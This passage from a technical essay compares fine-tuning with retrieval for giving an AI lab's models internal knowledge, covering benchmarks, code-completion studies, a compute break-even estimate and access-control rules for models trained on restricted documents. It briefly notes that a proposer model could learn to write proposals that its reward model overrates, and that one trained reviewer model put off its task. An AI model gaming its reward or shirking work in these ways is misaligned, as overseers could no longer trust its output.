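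In the mixed version, half the synthetic text consists of open questions, each with a short explanation and an answer. Training on answers without explanations gave poor results. For the other half, a model devises a study strategy for each document, then rewrites the document according to it. With 700 million tokens of this text, most of it written by a 70B model, Llama 3.1 8B scored 67.0% closed-book. That was 1.7 points, or 2.6% in relative terms, above the 65.3% the same model scored with retrieval. The closed-book score rose to 68.2% when each rewritten document also had to focus on a particular question.

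Han and colleagues then used this last version on two 8B models and two more collections, LongHealth (400 long medical documents) and FinanceBench (1,367 financial documents).

| Questions | Model | Retrieval | Fine-tuning | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | Llama 3.1 8B | 65.3% | 68.2% | 69.7% |
| QuALITY | Qwen3 8B | 69.2% | 70.1% | 73.6% |
| LongHealth | Llama 3.1 8B | 70.0% | 71.2% | 80.3% |
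| LongHealth | Qwen3 8B | 73.7% | 76.7% | 82.3% |
| FinanceBench | Llama 3.1 8B | 48.0% | 52.6% | 54.3% |
| FinanceBench | Qwen3 8B | 58.8% | 55.5% | 60.2% |

Fine-tuning won in five of the six settings, with an average relative gain of 2.6% across all six. The solid win is Llama's on QuALITY. Llama's lead of 1.2 points on LongHealth amounts to about five of the 400 questions. FinanceBench has only 150 questions, so each score has a standard error of about four points, and neither the win nor the loss there is convincing.

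The results in the last column are more impressive. A trained model with retrieval beat an untrained model with retrieval every time, by an average of 5.9 points (9.1% in relative terms). The difference was nine or ten points on LongHealth. A lab that cares only about good answers should apparently both train the model and give it retrieval.

The retrieval in these tests was strong for a single search. An 8B embedding model fetched 128 chunks, and an 8B reranker picked the best eight. But the model couldn't look at the results and search again, as a research agent would. It also got no training, while the fine-tuned model was trained on hundreds of millions of tokens. The same retrieval system might not do as well on 60,000 documents. *Retrieval Augmented Generation Compositionality* (2026) tested 450 configurations on collections of 5,000 to 200,000 documents and found that the best combination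 of techniques changed as the collection grew. Three techniques whose separate gains predicted a 47% improvement delivered 17% when used together.

Scale is also a problem for fine-tuning. The 265 documents are a small collection, yet fine-tuning on them required synthetic text about 400 times their length. Larger models learn more efficiently. From fitted curves, Han and colleagues estimate that a 14B model would match retrieval with 102 times the original amount of text, an 8B model with 142 times and a 1.7B model with 813 times. The largest model they trained was 14B, so it is unknown whether this trend continues up to the models that labs use for research.

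Each synthetic text also had to identify its source document, because accuracy dropped without this. A lab would therefore have to keep project names and dates in the training text, including codenames it might prefer to leave out.

The kind of fine-tuning matters too. Han and colleagues cite an earlier attempt to teach Llama 8B the QuALITY documents through an adapter, which reached only 59.3%. Adapters are attractive to a lab because it can attach them for only some users, but this result suggests they may hold fewer of the facts.

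### The part that doesn't need the secrets

Han and colleagues suspected that the model learned facts from the synthetic documents, and that the synthetic questions trained it to recall facts and reason with them. That skill shouldn't depend on the subject.

One experiment trained a model on rewritten QuALITY stories together with questions about the medical records in LongHealth. The model answered questions about the stories better than after training on the rewritten stories alone, even though the medical questions contain nothing about the stories. Training with questions about the stories instead of the medical records improved its answers further, so the story questions must also have conveyed some facts.

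*DKL* (2026) reports a similar effect within one book. A 7B model answered questions about chapters four and five better when it was trained on the book's text plus questions about the first three chapters than when it was trained on the text alone.

A lab could therefore teach the general skill with questions about published papers, which need no access control, and write fewer questions about restricted documents, or perhaps none. But the model in Han and colleagues' experiment still needed the stories in its training data. A lab would likewise have to train its model on documents about a failed experiment before the model could recall facts about it.

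If practice on public questions also improves answers with retrieval, a lab could get some of the extra 5.9 points without training on any internal documents. The experiment doesn't show whether it does, because the models that used retrieval after training had trained on the same documents they were retrieving. Testing this would take only one more training run, on public papers and questions about them, followed by a test with retrieval from the lab's own store. I expect some benefit, but less than 5.9 points.

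### Questions that need several facts

Explaining the diverged run requires two facts from two documents, and most tests so far require less than that. Yang, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-Tuning vs. RAG for Multi-Hop Question Answering with Novel Knowledge*, tested three 7B models from 2023 on multiple-choice questions that require several facts about events of 2024. (This is Zhuoyi Yang, not Zitong Yang, who wrote the dissertation on EntiGraph.) The retrieval system fetched 20 chunks, and a small reranker chose four.

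| Condition | Mistral 7B | Llama 2 7B | Llama 2 7B Instruct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 27.6% | 27.8% | 32.6% |
| Retrieval | 65.4% | 67.2% | 75.3% |
| Fine-tuning on the articles | 32.0% | 32.9% | 39.2% |
| Fine-tuning on questions and answers | 81.3% | 83.2% | 88.4% |

Fine-tuning on articles did little, as in 2023. Fine-tuning on questions and answers beat retrieval by 13 to 16 points, but that margin may not reflect learned facts alone. The training and test questions came from the same passages, though different models wrote them. The fine-tuned models also had a special output that could only choose among the four options, and they had seen thousands of examples of such questions. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that this kind of training can mix up learning facts with learning the test format. They could have separated the two by training on questions about some events and testing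 on others.

The questions were also easier than "several facts" suggests. A model wrote each one from a passage of about 200 tokens, so the facts needed to answer it were usually within a few sentences of each other, and a search that found the passage found them all. The questions therefore didn't test the lab's problem, where half the answer is in someone else's project.

Zhao and colleagues tested something closer to it. In one example, the question is how many members of parliament a diplomat could hope to meet individually during a four-year term. Knowing that an invented diplomat met 107 helps, but the question doesn't mention him. Fine-tuned models were generally poor at using facts in this way, even facts they could state when asked directly. Training on worked examples of such reasoning helped, but scores stayed fairly low and answers to direct questions got worse.

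The same models could solve every one of these tasks when given the fact in their input, because Zhao and colleagues had removed the tasks they couldn't. The test is therefore easier for retrieval than real use, where a search has to find the fact first. A researcher who asks what learning rate to use may not use any words from the old write-up.

Wu and colleagues found much the same with models from OpenAI. After training on facts about 25 invented people, the models could reproduce the answers almost perfectly, but none was noticeably better than before at identifying which of two people was heavier. Models trained on answers to news questions also tended to repeat those answers when the year in the question was changed to a future one. A lab's model might similarly give the settings of last month's run when someone asks about this month's.

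*CRMA* (2026), a small pilot, points the other way. It compared the two routes on three people's collections of notes, with 50 questions each, and found retrieval better for looking things up and fine-tuning better for drawing inferences. The retrieval side used a much stronger model, which makes the fine-tuned model's wins more surprising, but they are hard to interpret with so few questions.

Zhao and colleagues trained on fairly little text and expect different trends in large-scale continued pretraining, so their results don't contradict those of Han and colleagues. The models are also from 2024, and newer ones may be better at reasoning with what they recall. But so far, the evidence that fine-tuning can match retrieval comes mainly from questions about one document at a time, and none of it covers code conventions or research judgement.

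### How many queries pay for the training

Retrieval makes the model read extra text for every question, while fine-tuning costs a lot once and then nothing extra per question. A model with $N$ weights needs about $2N$ operations to read or write a token and about $6N$ to train on one. If a model with $M$ weights writes $D$ synthetic tokens and retrieval adds $r$ tokens to each query, the two routes cost the same after

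$$\frac{2MD + 6ND}{2Nr} = \frac{D}{r}\left(\frac{M}{N} + 3\right) \text{ queries.}$$

For the largest run by Han and colleagues, generating 700 million tokens with a 70B model takes about $9.8 \times 10^{19}$ operations, and training an 8B model on them takes about $3.4 \times 10^{19}$. If retrieval adds 5,000 tokens to each query, processing them takes $8 \times 10^{13}$ operations. The two routes therefore use equal compute after about 1.6 million queries, which the invented lab would reach in 82 days at 20,000 searches a day.

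Several things could change this figure substantially. Han and colleagues trained on the text twice. If the 700 million tokens count each text only once, training takes twice as much compute and break-even rises to about 2.1 million queries. Caching, which stores the model's intermediate results for passages it has already read, reduces the compute needed for retrieval. If it saved three quarters of the reading, break-even would be 6.6 million queries.

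The reranker has the opposite effect. Suppose the 5,000 tokens are eight chunks of 625. An 8B reranker that reads all 128 candidates has to process 80,000 tokens, sixteen times as many as the model that answers. Including this computation lowers the break-even point to about 97,000 queries, or five days. A much smaller reranker would avoid most of this computation but might give worse results.

But these figures cover only 265 documents. If the invented lab's 60,000 documents average 2,000 tokens, they total 120 million tokens, and 400 times as much synthetic text would be 48 billion. Without the reranker, fine-tuning would then break even after about 113 million queries, which would take the lab more than 15 years. Even with the expensive reranker, it would take 11 months. New results arrive every day, and each retraining to add them or remove a withdrawn document adds to the cost.

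The small training run would cost about $280. Han and colleagues put it at 18.5 hours on one H100, a common AI chip, at its theoretical top speed, and the $280 assumes a fifth of that speed and a price of $3 an hour. A lab with 265 important documents could ignore the cost and choose on accuracy and security. Combining fine-tuning with retrieval gave the best answers in every setting, but a lab that did this would have no break-even point, because it would pay for the training and still pay for every search.

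## Testing whether retrieval conveys research know-how

Those tests all used questions that the documents could answer. Know-how is harder to convey because it lies in thousands of small decisions, and people rarely write down their reasons. Someone who read five hundred of an engineer's logs would start to see how she thinks. A search that returns the five closest passages gives the model only five of her decisions from which to guess the pattern. Fine-tuning can train the model on all five hundred logs, which is the main argument for it here.

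A lab's know-how includes its coding style, such as how people name things and log errors. It also includes fluency with internal tools that nobody outside the lab has used, and judgement about which experiments will work. Most of the evidence is about code, and very little is about judging a lab's own experiments.

### House style in code

*RAG or Fine-tuning?* (Wang, Gao and colleagues, 2025) reports one of the largest tests on private code, using more than 160,000 internal C++ files from Tencent, the company behind WeChat. Of these, 120,000 served as both the retrieval store and the training text. The 50,000 test cases came from other files. In each, a model saw 20 lines of code and had to predict the next one. The table gives the share of predicted lines that exactly matched the original, averaged over six models with 0.5 to 7 billion weights.

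| Condition | Exact matches |
|---|---|
| Neither | 24.8% |
| Retrieving definitions of the functions in use | 27.0% |
| Fine-tuning | 44.2% |
| Retrieving similar code with the best embedding model | 49.2% |
| Retrieving similar code by keywords | 53.8% |
| Fine-tuning and keyword retrieval | 57.4% |

The keyword method, BM25, ranks passages by the words they share with the query and gives rare words more weight. The choice of search method mattered more than the choice between retrieval and fine-tuning. Retrieval with the worst embedding model scored 24.2%, the same as adding random code. Fine-tuning scored higher than three of the five search methods.

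Fine-tuning also gained little from more code, improving by 0.35 points when the number of files rose from 90,000 to 120,000, compared with 2.26 for keyword retrieval. The fine-tuned models also lost some of their earlier ability. Their average score on HumanEval, a public set of programming problems, fell from 44.7% to 34.0%. With retrieval, adding five pieces of code to the input made it about ten times as long and cut the models' speed by 78%.

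Finkler, Janssen and colleagues at IBM (2026) came to the opposite conclusion in *Automated Customization of LLMs for Enterprise Code Repositories Using Semantic Scopes*. They worked with two private codebases, a database system and a facilities management platform. A semantic scope is a piece of code that forms a complete unit, such as the arguments of a function call or the body of a loop. They trained models to complete one scope and then stop. Developers helped choose 329 test cases from files kept out of training, and a search confirmed that the desired code didn't appear in the training data.

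Each score is the number of single-character edits needed to turn a model's output into the real code, so lower is better. These results are for one 8B model, Granite, on the database code. The "best part" score covers only the opening stretch of the output that comes closest to the real code.

| Code to complete | Retrieval, best part | Fine-tuning, best part | Retrieval, whole output | Fine-tuning, whole output |
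|---|---|---|---|---|
| Function call | 82 | 42 | 9,560 | 45 |
| Logging call | 170 | 129 | 10,188 | 144 |
| Function body | 338 | 321 | 9,359 | 1,266 |
| "For" loop | 301 | 238 | 10,627 | 815 |
| "If" branch | 194 | 229 | 10,897 | 239 |
| "Else" branch | 171 | 189 | 15,138 | 189 |

The last two columns mostly measure whether the model stops at the right point. With retrieval, it kept writing for thousands of characters past the end of the answer. A simple program could cut off a function call at its closing bracket, so this problem isn't a good reason to train a model. The "best part" columns give a fairer comparison. There, fine-tuning still does clearly better on function and logging calls, where the codebase has firm conventions, but retrieval does better on "if" and "else" branches.

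Several differences between the studies could explain why they disagree. Finkler and colleagues at IBM searched with a small, general-purpose text embedding model, and the Tencent results show that a poor embedding model can eliminate the benefit of retrieval. The IBM team also made sure that the answer wasn't in the training data, while Wang and colleagues at Tencent removed only duplicate files. Programmers often copy and adapt code, so the next line may have existed word for word in another Tencent file, where a keyword search could find it. The training data also differed, since IBM used examples shaped like the task and Tencent used plain files. IBM therefore compared good fine-tuning with weak retrieval, while Tencent came closer to comparing weak fine-tuning with good retrieval.

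Most of the models in these comparisons were small. In *A Deep Dive into Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Code Completion*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested retrieval at WeChat with 26 models of up to 671 billion weights. Senior developers prepared 100 functions for the models to complete, and retrieval drew on 1,669 internal projects. The study compared retrieval methods with each other, not with fine-tuning. DeepSeek-V3, the largest model, scored 35.2 out of 100 for similarity to the real code without retrieval, 42.2 with function definitions and 60.3 with similar functions. The smallest model gained only 7 points from similar functions. A few older models got worse with any retrieval, but larger models generally made better use of examples. This favours retrieval at an AI lab, whose models are probably much larger than any fine-tuned in these studies.

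In both Tencent studies, examples of similar code helped far more than definitions. A lab that wants retrieval to convey its style should therefore index its code and not rely on the style guide. It should also combine keyword search with embedding search. For 64 of the 100 WeChat functions, keyword search and the best embedding model returned completely different examples, and using both worked best for most models.

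### Fluency with internal tools

Jane Street, a trading firm, writes most of its software in OCaml, a fairly rare programming language, and uses its own systems for building and reviewing code. In his talk *Building AI-Powered Developer Tools at Jane Street*, Crepezzi (2025) said his team trained a model on the firm's code, expecting the same model with added knowledge of internal libraries and habits. This didn't work as they had hoped. The model had seen finished code, but developers wanted it to respond to requests for changes.

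The team needed examples that each combined what a developer could see, the request, and the resulting edit. The firm's records didn't contain these. Descriptions of new features were too long and often covered 500 to 1,000 lines of changes, and the messages attached to smaller changes could be as uninformative as "Summary Z". So the team began saving developers' workspaces throughout the day, perhaps every 20 seconds, and recording whether the code could be built. If a build failed and later succeeded, the error and the repair became a training example. A language model wrote a detailed description of each edit, then shortened it until it read like something a developer would type.

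The team then used reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good results. A program applied each proposed edit to the codebase and checked whether the result compiled and passed its tests. Crepezzi gave no performance figures, so his account doesn't show how well any of this worked. But it suggests that know-how can be found in the steps between a broken build and a working one, which are missing from both the finished code and the wiki. A lab could record the same kind of steps for failed training runs and index them, so that a search for an error returns how a colleague fixed it.

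Training a model on what people do can also teach it their bad habits. Jane Street spent months training another model to review code, but when the team gave it some code, it replied that it would do the review tomorrow.

C3 AI, which sells software for building business applications, does report figures. In *Why C3 AI Fine-Tunes Its Own Models*, Delgoshaie, Vaddi and colleagues (2026) gave models 97 tasks in the company's own programming framework. Each task was an empty function with a description, and the researchers ran tests on the code the model wrote.

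| Set-up | Tasks passed | Time per task |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, one search of the documentation | 11% | 1–2 seconds |
| The same models as agents, with skills and tools | 60–61% | about 2 minutes |
| Narwhal, C3 AI's fine-tuned 27B model | 74% | under 1 second |

This is a vendor's unreplicated test of its own model, in a post that argues for fine-tuning. The 14-point lead over the agents amounts to about 14 tasks, and each score has a standard error of nearly five points. Delgoshaie and colleagues don't say whether they kept the tested functions out of Narwhal's training code. They also didn't give Narwhal the agents' tools, so the test doesn't show how well the two approaches work together.

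The 11% is an unfair measure of retrieval because the models could search only once, and only through documentation rather than similar code. Letting the same models work as agents added about 50 points without any training. A two-minute wait is too long for a programmer who needs the next line of code, but it hardly matters for an agent that works on an experiment overnight.

### Judging which experiment will work

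Good judgement about which ideas will work would save a lab more than good code style, since every failed idea uses up computing time. In *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, Wen, Si and colleagues (2025) tested this judgement by giving a model a research goal and two ideas and asking which would perform better. They took the pairs from conference papers that compared both ideas, and counted the one that won on more benchmarks as better. They fine-tuned GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model, on 6,000 pairs and tested it on 1,585 others. At least one idea in each test pair appeared after 1 June 2024, when the model's training data ended.

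The models could also search for research papers from before that date. With search, the untuned GPT-4.1 chose correctly 51.9% of the time, and other leading models did about the same or slightly better. The fine-tuned GPT-4.1 reached 77.0% with the same search.

Wen and colleagues never tested retrieval of the 6,000 pairs, so this result doesn't establish that a lab has to train judgement into a model. The fine-tuned model had learned from those pairs, while the untuned models could find only papers and had no solved pair in their instructions as an example. Perhaps an untuned model would also have done well if it could look up the 20 most similar pairs and their outcomes. A lab choosing between retrieval and fine-tuning needs to see that setup compared with the fine-tuned model.

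The scoring also makes the untuned models look worse than they were. The researchers asked about each pair once with the ideas in each order, and marked it correct only if both answers were right. Random guessing would therefore score 25%, not 50%. A model that contradicted itself on 20% of pairs and got 65% of the others right would score 0.8 × 0.65 = 52%. Some of the gain from fine-tuning may therefore come from more consistent answers rather than better judgement.

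Retrieval helped when it supplied enough detail. On a sample of 600 pairs, the untuned GPT-4.1 scored 42.0% without papers, 38.8% with paper abstracts and 53.0% with summaries of the full text. A lab should therefore index full write-ups, because the summaries people circulate may leave out the useful details.

Training on explanations worked much worse than training on outcomes. GPT-4.1 scored about 48% when the researchers trained it on its own written reasoning, keeping only reasoning that had led to correct answers. They suspect the reasoning was often unsound even when the answer was right. What the successful model learned from outcomes alone would be hard to put into a written guide.

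Two smaller tests come closer to real use. On 45 pairs about language models, the fine-tuned system got 29 right, compared with 22 for the majority vote of five experts. On 33 unpublished pairs, the system got 21 right. The second result is more relevant to a lab, whose ideas are also unpublished, but it is weak evidence because someone flipping a coin would get at least 21 right about 8% of the time.

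In *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation*, Mule, Garikaparthi and Patwardhan (2026) repeated the exercise with 11,488 pairs from public leaderboards. Fine-tuning raised the score of Qwen3-8B, a small open model, from 20.1% to 77.1%, while GPT-5 scored 61.1% without fine-tuning. But the researchers didn't separate training and test ideas by date, so the model could learn which methods were winning in the same years as the test ideas. On pairs from 2024 onwards in fields outside language processing, the fine-tuned model scored 45.7% and GPT-5 scored 46.0%. The best version of the small model, also trained with reinforcement learning, reached only 49.1%. This study didn't test retrieval either.

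Newer models have useful judgement without special training. Bansal, Pareja and colleagues (2026) asked five current models to predict how 269 changes would affect solutions to eight past machine-learning competitions, in *Can LLMs predict the outcomes of machine learning experiments?* Claude Opus 5.5 predicted the direction of the effect correctly 82% of the time and GPT-6 Astra 76%. Opus 5.5's predictions explained about half of the variation in the results. However, general knowledge helps a lot in public competitions, and models are less familiar with a lab's own training runs. The models also saw no records of past experiments. Bansal and colleagues cite a separate study in which such records improved predictions.

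### The same records in the input or in the weights

One recent experiment comes close to the missing comparison. In *Language Models Learn to Improve Language Models*, Lin, Wang and colleagues (2026) had models propose changes to how a language model is built or trained, then ran the training and measured whether the loss fell. They took 300 records of earlier experiments, each with a proposed change and its measured effect, and either put them in a model's input or fine-tuned the model on them. They then tested the model on new tasks. The gains below are in thousandths of a bit per byte, a measure of loss, and a positive number means the changes helped on average.

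| Model | Average gain | Harmful proposals |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B alone | −7.94 | 70.4% |
| The same, with 300 records in its input | 4.04 | 40.8% |
| The same, fine-tuned on the records | −12.19 | 71.5% |
| The same, fine-tuned only on successful records | −22.95 | 66.5% |
| GPT-6-sol alone | 6.51 | 52.5% |
| GPT-6-sol with 300 records in its input | 6.15 | 29.6% |
| Qwen3.8-27B trained with the researchers' method | 17.06 | 39.2% |

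Reading the records helped Qwen, but fine-tuning on the same records made its average proposal worse. This is the strongest evidence here that retrieval can convey judgement. However, the plain fine-tuning was weak because it taught the model to imitate 300 earlier proposals, whereas Wen and colleagues trained theirs to pick the winner in each of 6,000 pairs.

The researchers' own method, LM2LM, combines the two routes. A second model, whose weights stay fixed, reads real records and predicts how well each new proposal will work. Qwen's reward is based on this prediction, so it can learn from thousands of proposals without anyone running them. The researchers periodically run some of the highest-rated proposals and add the real results to the records. Without this step, Qwen could learn to write proposals that the second model overrates.

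Qwen trained with LM2LM had a higher average than GPT-6-sol with the records, but it won only 51.7% of their direct comparisons on these tasks. A minority of large differences must therefore account for most of its lead, which is less secure than it looks from the averages. On a second type of language model, Qwen won 72.2% of comparisons, but there were only 18 test situations.

Early comparisons suggested that fine-tuned models handled unfamiliar problems worse than models given examples in their input. Mosbach, Pimentel and colleagues (2023) pointed out in *Few-shot Fine-tuning vs. In-context Learning* that those studies had compared models of different sizes. When they used models of equal size and equal numbers of examples, they found that fine-tuned models could handle unfamiliar problems well too.

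Lampinen and Chaudhry (2025), in *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning*, also compared the two routes using the same information and found that models could use it more flexibly when it was in the input than when they were fine-tuned on it. The reversal curse is one case where training falls short, although their fine-tuned models sometimes overcame it. To remedy this, they had a model work out what follows from the material and added these conclusions to the training data. The synthetic texts in the previous section work similarly.

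Training has the advantage when new cases resemble old ones. *Fine-tuning vs. In-context Learning in Large Language Models* (2026) tested this with invented formal languages, which are sets of meaningless strings that follow fixed rules. A model can't know these rules beforehand, so it has to learn them from examples. With 32 examples in the input, a number that every model could fit, models learned the language less well than they did through fine-tuning. Results from examples in the input also varied widely between models. House style resembles this test, since new logging calls will look like old ones. A new kind of experiment is more like the problems where reading has the advantage.

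### What better retrieval could add

Most of the comparisons above gave retrieval one search and a few passages, but an agent can keep searching. For the diverged run, it could start from the shape of the loss curve, find three similar older runs, and check what their teams had changed. It would then have some of the experience that an engineer uses, but only if someone had recorded the earlier decisions.

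A *skill file* is a set of written instructions that an agent loads when it starts a certain kind of task. The invented lab could write one for diverged runs, with instructions on which settings to check first and when to give up. An engineer can read the exact instructions and correct them in minutes without retraining anything, but she can include only what she can put into words. C3 AI's agents had both skills and tools, and the company didn't measure the two separately.

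Worked examples can cover some of what the instructions leave out. A file might include five real cases of someone deciding whether to save a run, with the evidence they had at the time and what happened next. The cases should include wrong decisions, because a model shown only successes can't learn when to stop. If a case comes from a restricted project, the file needs that project's access permissions.

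A lab can skip much of the record selection if its model accepts long inputs. At 1,000 tokens each, 300 records take 300,000 tokens, which fits in models that accept a million. The 6,000 pairs that Wen and colleagues used would take about 6 million at that length, so the model would still need a search to choose among them. Lin and colleagues found that GPT-6-sol can use 300 records to avoid bad ideas. Its harmful proposals fell from 52.5% to 29.6%, but its average gain didn't rise.

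None of these studies compares a fine-tuned model with a 2026 frontier model that can search thousands of a lab's past experiments, so a lab would have to run that test itself.

### A test on the lab's own past experiments

The invented lab could choose 1 April as its cut-off date. Experiments that finished before then go into both the retrieval store and the training data, and experiments that started later become the test. The lab leaves out any that were running on that date. It also has to check that the base model wasn't trained on the later results, for example through published papers or stored transcripts.

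The lab would pair ideas that shared a goal and a measure of success, as Wen and colleagues did. Both ideas in a pair should come from the same project, because experiments in different projects differ in too many other ways. The descriptions should come from proposals and configuration files written before the run, because someone who writes up an experiment afterwards knows how it ended and will describe the winner with more confidence. To check for this, the lab could blank out the technical content and ask a model to guess the winner from the remaining wording. If the model does better than chance, the descriptions reveal the outcome.

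The outcomes can leak in less obvious ways:

- A wiki page from March may contain a result that someone added in June, so the store needs the version from 1 April.
- A successful setting often becomes the default in the lab's code, so the code also has to date from before the cut-off.
- If a description mentions three follow-up experiments on one idea and none on the other, the first idea probably won.

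The lab would then run the same base model in at least five conditions: alone, with ordinary documents, with past pairs and their outcomes, fine-tuned on those pairs, and fine-tuned with the pairs also available. The published work lacks a comparison between retrieving the pairs and fine-tuning on them. Both conditions should use the same pairs, and the lab should let the retrieval model search several times. The lab would have to decide separately who may use the fine-tuned model afterwards.

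Each pair should appear in both orders. The lab should report how often each model contradicts itself and how often its consistent answers are right, since a single score mixes the two. It also needs plenty of pairs. If two conditions differ by $\Delta$ and exactly one of them is right on a share $s$ of the pairs, the standard error of the difference over $n$ pairs is

$$\sqrt{\frac{s - \Delta^2}{n}}.$$

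With $s = 0.3$ and a true difference of five points, the standard error is 2.7 points for 400 pairs and 1.7 for 1,000. A test with 400 pairs could therefore easily miss the difference, while one with 1,000 would probably show it. Pairs that share an experiment aren't independent, so the lab may need more pairs than the formula indicates.

A second round could add new results to the store every day while leaving the fine-tuned model as it was on 1 April. This would be an unfair test of learning but closer to real use, where a store can include an experiment that failed yesterday, while a fine-tuned model can't be updated with it until the next training run. For each prediction, the store should contain only results from before the experiment being predicted began.

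Researchers from other teams who haven't heard the results should judge some of the same pairs. If they do no better than the models, the descriptions may lack the information needed to judge them. The lab also has results only for ideas that somebody thought worth running. A model could choose well among those and still be poor at rejecting bad ideas, which is a large part of research judgement. The lab could test how well a model rejects bad ideas by running a small random sample of cheap proposals that its researchers had turned down.

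## Deciding who may use a model trained on restricted documents

A model fine-tuned on the invented lab's past experiments would have learned from thousands of records that most of its users aren't allowed to open. A permission filter on search can't help when the model answers from its weights without searching. The lab has to limit who may use the model, or build it so that parts of it can be disabled for some users.

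### One model for every team

Suppose the lab fine-tunes one model on all 60,000 documents and gives it to all 400 staff. A researcher who isn't allowed to read the write-up of the failed experiment asks what learning rate to use with low-precision arithmetic. The model's answer is that such runs tend to diverge above $3 \times 10^{-4}$. He got this answer without attacking the model. Bhatt and colleagues point out that fine-tuning is meant to make a model absorb what its documents contain, so training one model on several departments' files removes the boundaries between those departments.

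They don't measure how often this happens, but the closed-book score of 68.2% that Han and colleagues reached with Llama 3.1 8B gives some idea. Anyone with a login to such a model could get the same answers, even without permission to open the documents. The figure probably overstates the risk from a casual user, who would have neither the list of possible answers nor questions written by someone who had read the text. But improving closed-book accuracy also increases how much the model can reveal to people without access to the documents.

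An output filter would have to determine whether the sentence about $3 \times 10^{-4}$ came from the restricted write-up or from a published paper, a document the researcher may read, or the model's general knowledge of training. Retrieval software has a list of the chunks that went into the input, but a fine-tuned model has no such list, because every training document adjusted the same weights, which the model uses for every word. Bhatt and colleagues therefore argue that commercial data-loss-prevention tools, which look for patterns such as account numbers, cannot detect whether an answer draws on something a particular user may not see. Comparing each answer with the 57,000 documents the researcher may not open would miss many paraphrases and block true statements that he could have found in a textbook.

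*Differential privacy* works on the training instead. It adds carefully measured noise, so that the trained model would have come out almost the same without any one document. If $M(D)$ is the model trained on documents $D$, and $D'$ is the same collection with one document missing, then for every set $S$ of possible models

$$\Pr[M(D) \in S] \le e^{\varepsilon} \, \Pr[M(D') \in S].$$

With $\varepsilon = 1$, including the document can make any outcome at most 2.7 times as likely. Bhatt and colleagues object that company secrets are usually spread over many related documents. The limit for a group of $k$ documents is $e^{k\varepsilon}$, so for a project described in 50 of them it is $e^{50}$, which is too large to protect anything. Making $\varepsilon$ small enough to protect the whole group would ruin the model. A lab also has reason to avoid the method because the failed experiment has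 only one write-up, and a model that would have come out the same without it is no use to the people who are allowed to know about the experiment.

### The every-document rule

Bhatt and colleagues propose that a person may use a fine-tuned model only if he may read every document in its training data. If the lab trained model $M$ on the documents $D_M$, and $R(d)$ is again the set of people who may read document $d$, the permitted users are

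$$U(M) = \bigcap_{d \in D_M} R(d).$$

Only people who may read every document in a model's training corpus may use the model. The same rule applies to summaries, but a summary has a handful of sources, while a training corpus has thousands. Only four people may read both the log of the diverged run and the older write-up, so a model trained on both could serve at most those four. The invented lab's research director may read almost everything, but a single file she may not open bars her from a model trained on all 60,000.

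In return, the lab gets a guarantee that doesn't depend on how the model behaves. No wording can make the model reveal a forbidden document to a permitted user, because it never learned from one. This holds only if the ACLs were right when the lab assembled the corpus. (Permissions that change after training are a separate problem.)

The guarantee also depends on the starting model. Bhatt and colleagues state the rule for fine-tuning a public model, which is what a bank or law firm would normally do. An AI lab would often start from its own unreleased model, which may already have been trained on internal code or old transcripts. Those count as training documents too, and if nobody kept a list of them, the lab can't work out who is allowed to use the fine-tuned model.

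### Choosing people and documents together

The lab could train a model on the few documents everyone may read, or on everything a single director may read. Bhatt and colleagues treat the choice between such extremes as a graph problem. They represent each person and each document as a point, and draw a line from a person to each document the ACL lets that person read. The rule then allows a set of people to use a model trained on a set of documents if every person has a line to every document. Such a pair of sets is called a *biclique*.

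Suppose four researchers share five documents. A may read documents 1 to 5, B may read 1 to 4, C may read 1 to 3, and D may read only document 1. Four candidate models are worth considering. A simple score for each is the number of lines it includes, which is its number of users times its number of documents.

| Training documents | Permitted users | Score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 5 | A | 1 × 5 = 5 |
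| 1 to 4 | A and B | 2 × 4 = 8 |
| 1 to 3 | A, B and C | 3 × 3 = 9 |
| 1 only | A, B, C and D | 4 × 1 = 4 |

The best model by this score is trained on three documents. A, B and C can use it, but D can't. Its training data leaves out document 4, even though A and B are both allowed to read that document.

Each step down the table adds a user and removes at least one document. The score multiplies the number of users by the number of documents they can all read, so very different models can score about the same. In the invented lab, a model for one person who could read all 60,000 documents would score 60,000. So would a model for all 400 staff trained on 150 documents that everyone may read, such as the travel policy and the guide to booking the cluster. A model for a team of 25 with 2,500 documents in common would score 62,500, but it is the only one of the three likely to be worth training.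 Bhatt and colleagues suggest, as future work, giving extra weight to important people and documents. A lab that did this would have to decide which documents matter for research, and a write-up of a failed run should count for more than the minutes of a meeting.

### How Copilot Tuning picks the documents

Microsoft's Copilot Tuning service lets companies fine-tune models on their own files, and Bhatt and colleagues say it uses an initial version of their approach. If an administrator names the people who should have the model, the problem is easy, because the software only has to go through the documents once and keep those that all of these people may read.

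If the administrator names nobody, the software has to look for a good biclique. Finding the largest one is NP-complete, which means that no known method is fast in every case. Bhatt and colleagues use a shortcut based on the ACLs that already exist:

1. Take one of the distinct ACLs as a candidate group of users.
2. Collect every document that all of them may read.
3. Add anyone else who may read all of those documents.
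4. Discard the candidate if it has too few users or too few documents, and otherwise score it.
5. Repeat for every other distinct ACL and keep the best.

In the example, documents 2 and 3 both have the ACL {A, B, C}. Starting from that ACL, the software collects documents 1, 2 and 3, finds that nobody else may read all three, and calculates a score of 9. The minimum sizes in step 4 let an administrator override the score. If a model needs at least four documents to be useful, the software would choose the model for A and B.

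The shortcut is fast when many documents share a few ACLs, which Bhatt and colleagues say is common in companies. With 500 distinct ACLs and 60,000 documents, it makes 30 million comparisons, which one computer can do quickly. It also finds the optimum whenever the best group of users is the ACL of some document.

The software can fail badly when the best group of users isn't the ACL of any document. Suppose A and B work together and invite a different guest to review each of three write-ups, which gives the ACLs {A, B, C}, {A, B, D} and {A, B, E}. The best model serves A and B on all three documents, for a score of 6. But no document has the ACL {A, B}, so the software never tries that group. Each of its candidates has three users and one document, for a score of 3. Research labs often invite guest reviewers. The simplest remedy is to add the lab's list of project teams to the candidates.

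A single model also leaves most people's access unused. The invented lab's graph has one line for each reader of each document, or 1.2 million lines for 60,000 documents with 20 readers each. The team of 25 accounts for about 5% of them. If the lab consisted of 16 such teams, 16 models would cover about a million lines. This is a best case, because real teams overlap and people change projects.

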